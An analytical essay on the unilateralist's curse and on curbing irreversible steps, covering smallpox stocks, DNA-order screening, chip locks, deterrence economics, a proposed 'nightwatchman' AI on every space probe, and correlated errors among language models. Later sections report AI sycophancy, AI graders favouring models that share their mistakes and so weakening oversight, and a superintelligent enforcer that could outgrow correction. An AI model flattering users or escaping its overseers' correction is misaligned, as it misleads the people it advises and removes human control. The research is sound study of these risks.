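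In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, set June 1999 as the date for destroying both collections. It has postponed the decision ever since. Supporters of destruction argue that an accident or theft could release a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century and to which most people now have no immunity. Supporters of keeping the virus, including the American and Russian governments, want to use it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. Either government can also block the plan alone, because neither wants to destroy its samples while the other might keep some.

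Nobody can be sure that only two collections of smallpox virus exist. In 2014 workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and two of them still contained live virus. A country that kept a secret collection would gain an advantage if other countries destroyed theirs, which is the main strategic argument against destruction.

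Destroying the samples would also achieve less than it would have in 1980. Scientists published the complete genetic sequence in the 1990s, and David Evans's horsepox work showed how a laboratory might build such a virus from purchased DNA. Destroying them would still end the risk that one of the two laboratories lets the virus out, but it could not stop a skilled team from making the virus.

### Declining to build

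Some actors never acquire the capability, and others give it up. Anderson names Japan, Australia and Switzerland among the many countries that could make nuclear weapons and have chosen not to. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. A government without a bomb cannot launch one in a panic or lose one to a thief. If it changes its mind, building one would take months or years, which gives others time to respond.

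Removing someone else's capability by force tends to delay them for less time. The Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, destroyed about 1,000 of its 4,700 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran's engineers still knew how to build them, and a decade later the country had better ones.

### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who wants to make a virus from its sequence usually has to buy DNA, so the companies that sell it can act as a checkpoint. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customers are. In 2024 the American government told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a stronger replacement within 90 days, but the deadline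 passed without one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening.

Screening is a weakest-link good. If 95 per cent of suppliers screen carefully, a determined buyer can go to the others, so the protection is much less than 95 per cent. Suppliers that try to screen can also fail. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 filled them. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let users avoid screening unless the manufacturers build it in.

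The checks also work better against some defectors than others. A supplier can refuse a stranger with no laboratory, but Evans was an established virologist at a respected university, and he received the DNA he ordered. Sincere unilateralists often have excellent credentials. To stop them, a supplier would have to check their identity and also require several independent people to approve the project.

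### Caps on resources and locks on chips

JordanStone proposes that a civilisation spread across many stars limit how much any one group may own. The limit would be below the minimum resources needed to cause a galaxy-wide disaster such as vacuum decay. No group could then cause one alone, so the physical requirements would impose a quorum. If triggering the disaster took the energy of 100 stars and no group could own more than ten, at least ten groups would have to combine their resources. With a limit of 99 stars, two would be enough.

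Nobody knows where the threshold is. Stone says that vacuum decay, if it is possible, might require the energy of one star or of a whole galaxy. A cap also does not protect against threats that need few resources, such as self-replicating spacecraft.

Someone would have to enforce the cap. Stone considers giving one enforcer far more than the cap allows, but it might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself, and he sees a deep tension between its powers and free will. He also considers having the other civilisations join forces against any that grew too large. That would avoid a single ruler, but a few civilisations could agree to ignore the cap and pool what they had, and he expects this to happen often among billions of civilisations. A third possibility, which he takes from the commenter Jacob Watts, is to build a monitoring system into every civilisation's infrastructure that would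 report dangerous projects but could not stop them.

A version of the same idea is closer to being practical for AI hardware, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. One design published in 2025 would seal into each chip a secure processor that blocks work that breaks agreed rules. Changing the rules could require signatures from several governments. As far as is publicly known, no chip on sale in 2026 worked this way. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, required only that exported chips be able to report their location, which would help one government track them but would not give several governments a joint veto.

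In May 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to its most capable model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. This rule protects against a single dishonest employee, but the company still decides who the two people are.

### When the capability stops being scarce

Shared custody works for things that are hard to copy. Enriched uranium is expensive to make and easy to count, so governments can guard it. Anderson counts 22 countries with enough suitable material for weapons. A permissive action link protects only the weapon that contains it, not a bomb that another country builds without one. As a capability gets cheaper, more people can make their own instead of asking the keyholders.

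Knowledge is harder to control than material. After spies passed the first bomb designs to the Soviet Union, the United States treated any new idea about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone had it, even if that person had no connection to the government. Officials later relaxed the policy, partly because rivals already had much of the information. Anderson quotes a former head of American nuclear security asking why anyone would steal a database on the properties of plutonium when the Russians had the data and the Israelis could work it out.

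Shamir notes that an organisation can remove a departing executive's share only if the executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. If the share is a number on a card, he can destroy the card, or the others can make the number useless by drawing a new curve. A scientist who has learned how to build a virus cannot discard that knowledge, and colleagues cannot make it useless, so a group that wants to control such a method by quorum has to decide who may develop it before anyone knows how.

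## Punishing defectors or preventing defection

Nobody can take away a method that a scientist already knows, but the threat of punishment may stop her from using it. This is an *ex post sanction*, a penalty that comes after the act. *Ex ante prevention* makes the act impossible or unauthorised beforehand, for example by using shared keys. Economists who study law have worked out when each does better, mostly by considering burglaries and industrial accidents.

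### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. Suppose an offence brings a gain of Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f. If U measures how much the offender values a given sum, the offence is worth

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

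A person commits an offence if its expected utility is more than they could get by spending their time on something else. For someone indifferent to risk, the deterrent effect depends only on the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the fine, f. If a company would earn $10 million from an unauthorised release and has a one in five chance of conviction, any fine above $50 million deters it. A fine above $500 million with a one in fifty chance of conviction deters it equally well.

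The larger fine also costs society less, since catching and convicting people takes police and courts. Becker says that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few people and punish them very heavily. He thinks the cost of catching people helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with few convictions. But offenders who enjoy risk are deterred more by a rise in the probability of conviction than by an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and he cites data on American felonies suggesting that offenders do enjoy risk.

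Later evidence also favours certainty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reports that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening sentences that are already long has a modest effect at most. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter with the same main title, concludes that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies:

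- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short time in jail led many people to pay overdue court fines.
- Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
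- Offending in Florida hardly changed at 18, the age at which penalties rise sharply.
- Young American men thought jail for car theft was about five percentage points more likely once they were legally adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently.

Nagin infers that lengthening a sentence deters people when it is short but does little when it is already long. He suggests that arrest matters so much because it can be the start of disapproval from family and friends and of damage to a career. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) gave policymakers the same ranking. Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment between its certainty and its severity, but Nagin notes that the effect of speed is unclear even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

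These studies concern common offences, whose perpetrators often know somebody who was caught, but few people have seen anyone punished for an irreversible step. Scientists and companies have reputations to lose, so the prospect of exposure might deter them more than it deters a car thief. But it can only deter people who expect exposure to be unpleasant. He Jiankui apparently expected admiration, and he was imprisoned only after the edited twins had been born.

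Becker's approach also assumes that society can tolerate some offences. He asks how many it should permit, given what it costs to prevent them. Cutting burglary by nine-tenths would be a great success, but the same reduction may be too little when a single offence is irreversible. If a hundred actors each independently have a 1 per cent chance of taking an irreversible step, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them takes it. Cutting each actor's chance by nine-tenths still leaves about a 10 per cent chance.

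### When liability does worse than regulation

*Liability* is a sanction that makes people pay for the harm they cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell compares it with requirements that people must meet before they act in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He finds that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the actor could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

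Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the problem of payment and lawsuits into a formula. An actor spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). An accident would do harm h, the actor's assets are y, and the chance that somebody sues is q. The actor chooses x to minimise

x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

Society would prefer the actor to minimise x + a(x) × h. The actor's own goal matches this only if a lawsuit is certain and the actor can pay for the harm in full.

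Suppose that spending x million dollars on care lowers the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). A laboratory with assets of $100 million studies a pathogen that could do $10 billion of harm, and there is a one in four chance that anybody could trace an outbreak back to the laboratory. Because it can lose no more than its assets, the laboratory will behave as if the harm were $25 million. It will spend $4 million on care and have a 20 per cent chance of an accident, whereas the best policy for society would be to spend $99 million and have a 1 per cent chance.

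The laboratory will also start projects it shouldn't. Its own expected cost is $9 million, so any project worth more than that looks attractive, although the expected cost to the world is about $2 billion. Shavell (2005) argues more generally that people who cannot pay for the harm they might do take part in dangerous activities too often and take too little care.

Insurance doesn't solve this, because such actors have little reason to buy it. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If they bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward damages they couldn't have paid anyway. The law could require a minimum level of assets to take part. But if the possible harm runs to trillions of dollars, no company would qualify, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

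Lawsuits are also least likely where the harm is greatest. Shavell notes that people may not sue over damage to health or the environment because its source is hard to trace or it is spread among many victims. A pandemic has both features, and a disaster that destroyed civilisation would leave no courts. A company that considered only its legal costs would therefore take more care to avoid a spill it could survive than a catastrophe that would destroy it.

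Liability's main advantage is that actors usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. The unilateralist's curse weakens this argument. The actor that goes ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the harm, so liability relies on the judgement of whoever is most mistaken. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the actors don't, and regulation can then correct their underestimates. A regulator that had collected the estimates of all twenty nations considering an aerosol programme would have this kind of knowledge.

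Finally, Shavell (2012) shows that examining people's conduct only after harm occurs is cheaper than checking everybody. If one laboratory in a thousand has an accident each year, a court examines only that one, while an inspector examines all thousand. That saving is worth having for ordinary accidents, but when a step is irreversible, the investigation begins only after the harm that the rules should have prevented.

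### What a sanction does to the curse

A sanction can reduce the curse even among well-meaning actors, provided they care somewhat about what happens to them. Suppose that each actor in the basic model also expects a penalty for acting, to which it gives a weight of s in the same units as its estimate. It will then go ahead only if its estimate is above s instead of 0, and the probability that at least one of N actors does so is

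P = 1 − F(s − V\*)^N

The table gives the results for a bad step worth −1 and a good one worth +1, with the same errors as before.

| Weight of the sanction | Bad step, 5 actors | Good step, 5 actors | Bad step, 20 actors | Good step, 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 96.8% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 57.8% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10.9% | 0.06% | 36.9% |

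With five actors, a sanction worth one standard deviation prevents most bad steps and hardly any good ones. It has much the same effect as the higher bar that careful reasoners would set for themselves, and it works even if nobody understands the curse. But whoever sets the penalty has to know roughly how many actors there are. A penalty that suits five actors is too weak for twenty, and one that suits twenty would stop five actors from taking many good steps.

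A majority vote among the five would still do better than the sanction. It blocks the good step just as often, about 3 per cent of the time, but lets the bad one through only 3.1 per cent of the time instead of 10.9. The sanction makes each actor demand stronger evidence but doesn't give any actor access to the others' evidence.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it is for causing harm or for acting without permission. A penalty for harm deters the most optimistic actor least, because that actor thinks harm is unlikely, and the most optimistic actor is the one most likely to go ahead. In the version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, an actor with an estimate of +1 should think there is a 24 per cent chance that the step is harmful, and one with an estimate of +2 should put it at 8 per cent. A penalty for acting without permission avoids this weakness,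 but only if it applies even when the step turns out well. If courts regularly forgive unauthorised successes, only harmful steps are punished and the weakness returns.

### Defectors who are hard to deter

The calculation assumes that the penalty is large enough to matter compared with the value of the step. For a sincere altruist who thinks the stakes are enormous, it may hardly matter. Suppose one standard deviation is equivalent to 100,000 lives, and an actor considering a release thinks a long prison sentence for himself would be as bad as losing 100 lives. His bar for acting rises from 0 to 0.001 standard deviations. With five actors like him, the chance that at least one takes the bad step stays at about 57.8 per cent.

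Threatening the cause a defector cares about might work better. Someone who wants modified mosquitoes to save lives may hold back if an unauthorised release would lead governments to suspend all such programmes. Mexico's planned ban on solar geoengineering experiments was close to a sanction of this kind. But such a ban affects everyone in the field and destroys much of the good that the restraint was meant to protect.

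Other actors expect to win. If a government believes that a new weapon has a 90 per cent chance of making it immune to retaliation, a punishment it would suffer only if it failed counts for a tenth of its nominal size. Overconfidence weakens the deterrent further. Once the government has started, the same threat may give it a reason to finish quickly.

Punishing a state is difficult even if it gains no such advantage, because other states can reduce its losses. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model the sanctions on Russian oil that followed the invasion of Ukraine. India bought far more Russian oil at a discount, which seems to have eased the pressure. Morgan and Xia estimate that the outcome closest to what happened reduced Russia's welfare by 0.87 per cent. An embargo would have reduced it by 1.45 per cent if India and China had each pursued their own interests without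 cooperating with either side, and the largest loss possible with their help was 2.15 per cent. A government that expects a step to save its harvests or secure its borders might easily accept a loss of that size.

Sometimes nobody knows whom to punish, or too many people are responsible to punish them all, as with the New Zealand farmers who spread the rabbit virus. If fifty laboratories held the same pathogen, governments might threaten to close all of them if it escaped and investigators couldn't tell from where. The threat would give the laboratories a reason to watch one another. But a laboratory that expects another to cause an outbreak anyway also expects to be closed whatever it does, so the threat deters it only to the extent that it trusts the others.

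### A monitor on every probe

Interstellar distances make punishment harder still. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, argues that no authority could keep order among distant settlements by punishing violations. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, settlements in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Punishing the aggressor would take a lot of resources, and each settlement would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the job to others.

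Settlements might be safe from conquest if defence were easier than attack, but Forethought describes three ways one settlement could still harm the others. It could start a race for territory in which everybody wastes resources on faster probes. It could trigger a disaster such as vacuum decay, which would leave nobody to punish it. Or it could create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that no outsider could breach. Even ordinary agreements would be hard to enforce. If people in two galaxies agreed to do each other favours and one side cheated, the other might keep doing favours for two million years before it found out.

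Forethought's alternative, taken from a supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*, is for every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI responsible for enforcement. The AI is called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts. It would remain more powerful than anyone in the settlement, and to do so it might have to monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent systems. It would let the inhabitants govern themselves but stop them from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. No probe could leave the settlement without a copy, so the monitoring would spread as far as the settlers did.

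The nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from legitimate authorities. If somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, for example, nightwatchmen elsewhere would learn to watch for it. But the warning could travel no faster than light. The nightwatchman at the site of the discovery would have to recognise the danger without help, and others might face an independent discovery before the warning arrived.

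The plan also depends on nobody launching a probe without a nightwatchman. A single fast probe that left early could found settlements outside the nightwatchman system. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until people have had time to decide on the design and the rules, which would require somebody to prevent unauthorised launches from the solar system in the meantime. That is much easier than enforcing rules between stars, because messages cross the solar system in hours and a government can inspect a launch site or arrest the people who run it.

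### What prevention can get wrong

A system that stops people before they act will stop some who would have done no harm. Suppose it monitors a million people with the skills to make a pathogen, ten of whom are planning an attack. If it flags 99 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about ten plotters and 1,000 innocent people. The authorities must then investigate all of them quickly, without treating a flag as proof of guilt.

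Mistaken prevention is also harder to notice than mistaken permission. Injuries eventually reveal that a regulator was wrong to approve a dangerous product, but when it blocks a safe one, nobody sees the benefits people would have had, and nothing prompts the regulator to reconsider.

The curse also applies to prevention when several governments can each use force to stop a defection. Suppose five nations could each bomb a laboratory that they suspected of building a weapon. If the laboratory is harmless and each nation has an independent 5 per cent chance of concluding that it is dangerous, the chance that at least one attacks is about 23 per cent.

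Putting one authority in charge removes that problem, but the authority can abuse its power. Forethought accepts that governments could also use counterterrorism surveillance to find dissidents, and says that nobody should trust any government today with such power. It hopes that future AI systems will provably enforce the universal code and do nothing else. Without a strong guarantee of this, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. This condition is demanding because engineers would have to prove what a superintelligent system would do over millions of years, and a nightwatchman that failed would be stronger than anyone who tried to correct it.

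Forethought also worries about locking in the wrong rules. A strict code that is hard to change could prevent moral progress, and a minimal one that is easy to change could let rogue actors alter it or find ways round it. The nightwatchmen could limit the damage by switching themselves off once the universe's expansion had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, though nothing would stop a galaxy from creating suffering within its own borders.

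If all the nightwatchmen shared one design, and that design had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 1 per cent chance that every settlement had the flaw. With a thousand different designs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, it would be practically impossible for all of them to be flawed, but at least one almost certainly would be. Variety is better if the main fear is that the nightwatchmen will become tyrants, but a single, thoroughly tested design is safer if the main fear is vacuum decay, because one flawed design may be enough for disaster.

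### Acting before the irreversible step

A state can punish preparation, which is a middle course between punishing people after the disaster and watching everyone in advance. Most dangerous steps take several stages, such as buying materials, building equipment and testing a prototype. If the authorities have an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each of three stages, they will catch about 66 per cent of the people who attempt all three. Arrest stops even people whom no threat would have deterred. It also lets the state try them while its courts still function, which they might not after the disaster.

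Preparation often looks like legitimate work, though. A scientist who orders viral DNA may be developing a vaccine, and a prosecutor might not be able to prove otherwise. Licensing makes prosecution easier, because working without a licence is then an offence whatever the scientist intended. It also brings in independent reviewers before the scientist has spent years on the project, when a refusal is easier to accept.

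Regulators can combine licences with liability. In Shavell's model, it is often best to require a minimum standard of care and also make actors pay for harm. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it would without liability, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous actors to exceed it. But if actors' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are too small, no one does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. For a step that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the licence therefore has to provide nearly all the protection. Liability can still help with smaller accidents, such as an infection that harms one laboratory worker.

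Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider the opposite danger, that fear of lawsuits will discourage innovations whose benefits go mostly to other people. They argue that a firm that complies with safety standards should sometimes be exempt from liability and sometimes face smaller penalties. A vaccine developer might deserve such protection, but a full exemption would give it less reason to reveal a danger it discovered after receiving its licence. The law could therefore make the exemption depend on prompt disclosure.

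Rewards for reporting raise the chance of detection, which is the part of a threat that seems to deter people most. A reward might have persuaded one of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans to report them. The US government pays people who expose fraud against it a share of the money it recovers, and competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. If a secret project needs ten people and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. This is the same formula as for the curse, except that here one person acting alone prevents the irreversible step.

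Reporting produces too many false alarms for the same reason. If each of ten people working on a harmless project had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it by mistake, the authorities would receive at least one report about 18 per cent of the time. That is tolerable if a report leads only to a confidential review, since the project can resume afterwards. Rewards for reporting become much less effective as projects need fewer people. With two participants who are each 10 per cent likely to report, the chance of a report falls to 19 per cent, and somebody working alone has no colleague to report him.

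## Shared AI advisers and errors made in common

Someone who works alone has no colleague to report him, but he may ask an AI system whether his plan is good. Others who could take the same step may ask the same system, or a rival that gives similar answers. If the advice is wrong, they will probably all be wrong in the same direction. *Error correlation* measures how closely different actors' mistakes match, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are identical.

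### How shared errors change the risk

To allow for a shared adviser, split each actor's error in the basic model into two parts:

d = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × e

Here c is the error that every actor takes from the adviser, e is the actor's own error, and ρ is the correlation between any two actors' total errors. Both c and e have a standard deviation of 1, and the square roots keep the standard deviation of the total error at 1, so the adviser makes no actor more or less accurate. For a given c, an actor holds back with probability F((−V\* − √ρ × c) / √(1 − ρ)). Raising this to the power N gives the chance that all N actors hold back for that c, and averaging over the distribution of c gives the overall chance.

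Suppose five nations are each deciding whether to approve an aerosol programme worth −1, and ρ is 0.5. If their common mistake is one standard deviation too favourable, each nation has a 34 per cent chance of approving the programme, and the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If the mistake is one standard deviation too unfavourable, the chance that at least one approves is 4 per cent. Averaged over all possible common mistakes, the chance that at least one approves is 41.4 per cent.

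The table gives the chance that the programme goes ahead under four arrangements. The 0.77 row uses the correlation between three language models' forecasting errors that Spiro (2026) measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

| Correlation (ρ) | Any of 5 may act | Any of 20 may act | Majority of 5 | Pooled estimate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 65.4% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
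| 0.77 | 31.7% | 45.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Common errors weaken the curse because they make a group behave like a smaller one, but they also make majority voting less effective. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and the table supports this. With a correlation of 0.5, even a very large electorate would approve the programme 7.9 per cent of the time, since votes can't cancel a mistake that all the voters share. Common errors also make it more likely that every nation will reject a good programme. All five nations would reject a programme worth +1 about 0.01 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, 1.5 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and 15.9 per cent of the time at a correlation of 1.

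A shared bias towards optimism undermines both kinds of protection. If the adviser makes every estimate one standard deviation too high, the harmful programme looks neutral on average, and a majority of five nations approves it half the time, whatever the correlation between their errors. The chance that at least one nation acts alone is 96.9 per cent if the errors are otherwise independent, and still 83.3 per cent at a correlation of 0.5.

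Correlation has a different effect if each nation's aerosols add to the damage. On average, 3.2 of the twenty nations release aerosols, whatever the correlation between their errors. When the errors are independent, usually a few nations release them, but when the errors are identical, either all twenty do or none does, so the worst outcome is far worse.

### When better advice makes a vote worse

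The idea that a shared adviser can harm a group even while helping each member comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings. This happens because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's next choice, whereas its own ranking would have added new evidence about the remaining applicants.

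A shared adviser can also make voting less reliable. Suppose five nations each average their own estimate of the aerosols with one from a shared adviser that is as accurate as they are and makes independent mistakes. Each nation's chance of wrongly favouring the −1 programme falls from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. If any of them may act alone, the chance of a release falls from 57.8 to 24.2 per cent. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3.1 to 3.9 per cent, because the adviser's mistake now affects every vote. If the nations pool their revised estimates, the error rate is 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent if they pool their original ones.

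They can avoid this by writing down their own estimates before consulting anyone. If they pool those five estimates and count the adviser's once, as a sixth, the chance of approving the programme falls to 0.7 per cent.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In every dataset, this did better than giving one person the AI's advice, because people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect. If all three judges were as reliable as the nations in the basic model and made independent errors, they would approve the −1 programme 6.8 per cent of the time, and the second person would have to judge only 27 per cent of cases.

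Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped begin the work on algorithmic monoculture, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate its dangers. They conclude that the common objections fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when employers rely on shared advice. Neither result is very reassuring about irreversible steps, since a firm that hires the wrong person can try again and its mistake does little harm to other firms.

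### How alike language models err

Actors who consult different AI systems may still get the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second, harder set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between models of similar size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

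Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The basic measure is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

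k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of questions, k would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of k also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

They also used language models to grade other models' answers, and the graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. One grader marked 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a stronger model made by another company. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the small model scored 41 per cent and the stronger one 51 per cent. If an actor asks a second AI system to check the first one's advice, the second may therefore endorse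 the first one's mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) directly tested voting among models by giving 15 of them the same legal questions and taking the majority's answer. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The best model is easy to identify on a test with known answers, but a new irreversible step has no known answer to check the models against.

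Spiro's study comes closest to the judgements that matter here, because it asked models to predict events. It put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three companies, all since superseded. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation probably comes from the measure itself, because when an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters will all have put its probability too low.

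All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The direction of the error that actors share could therefore depend on how they phrase the question. A nation might get too hopeful an answer if it asked whether its aerosols would succeed, and too gloomy an answer if it asked whether they would cause droughts.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such correlations mean. If some questions are harder than others, models will fail on the same ones without having influenced each other or learned from the same sources. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty in two datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if nearly all the models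 share a blind spot, the questions it affects will merely look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models.

When voters err together, the vote fails whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If models fail on a question because nobody has the relevant evidence, adding human experts won't help much, but waiting for better evidence might. If they fail because they learned from the same texts, people with other sources could correct them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that people and language models erred on different items when predicting the results of neuroscience studies, which is a condition for mixed teams to do better than either alone.

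### When AI agents make the choice

An actor may also let an AI agent decide whether to go ahead. Careful reasoners who can't communicate sometimes have to choose at random, so that they can act differently even when their evidence is the same. In the example of the 15 scientists, each one with a good signal publishes about 14.5 per cent of the time. If the random choices of 15 AI agents always matched, either every agent with a good signal would publish or none would. The group would publish a bad paper only about 14 per cent of the time, down from 42.6 per cent when the choices are independent, but would suppress a good one about 85 per cent of the time, up from 17.7. Its average error rate would be about 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

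Language models seem to have trouble acting differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while human participants varied theirs. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents aimed for a third of their members to take part. Reasoning before choosing moved the groups closer to this target, and it helped more when each agent's task had a different subject line than when all four had the same one. The subject line was incidental to the task, so agents working from the same news report or government briefing might also have trouble acting differently.

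### Whether people who use the same assistant converge

Similar models lead people to make the same errors only if people take their advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made quite different choices. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence was towards the truth.

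*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no such narrowing in political opinions. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, or discussed travel as a comparison. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the policy discussions, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The six models moved people's views in much the same way, so using a different one would probably not have influenced a person very differently.

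Creative work gives clearer evidence of convergence. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, reports that only 6 per cent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with all of the human ones. It also describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players to choose similar openings. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), diversity fell most when people copied the AI's work, and less when people and AI both contributed. But AI sometimes increases variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people made more unique guesses when some of the other players in their group were AI agents.

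Experienced forecasters may resist the influence of a shared AI adviser. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but they also moved towards the true outcomes, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study was too small to rule out an influence, as it had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A government with no climate scientists of its own would have more reason to defer to an AI adviser.

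### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If an adviser only repeated each nation's opinion back to it, the nations' errors would stay independent, and the chance that at least one of five released the aerosols would stay at 57.8 per cent. If the adviser also made each plan look better by half a standard deviation, the chance would rise to 84.2 per cent.

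Flattery could instead strengthen whatever opinion a user already holds. That would not change the decisions of actors who go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero, since estimates below zero would only fall further. But actors who set a higher bar would go ahead more often. Four actors who require an estimate above 1 take the −1 step 8.8 per cent of the time. If flattery added 0.5 to every favourable estimate, they would take it 24.2 per cent of the time.

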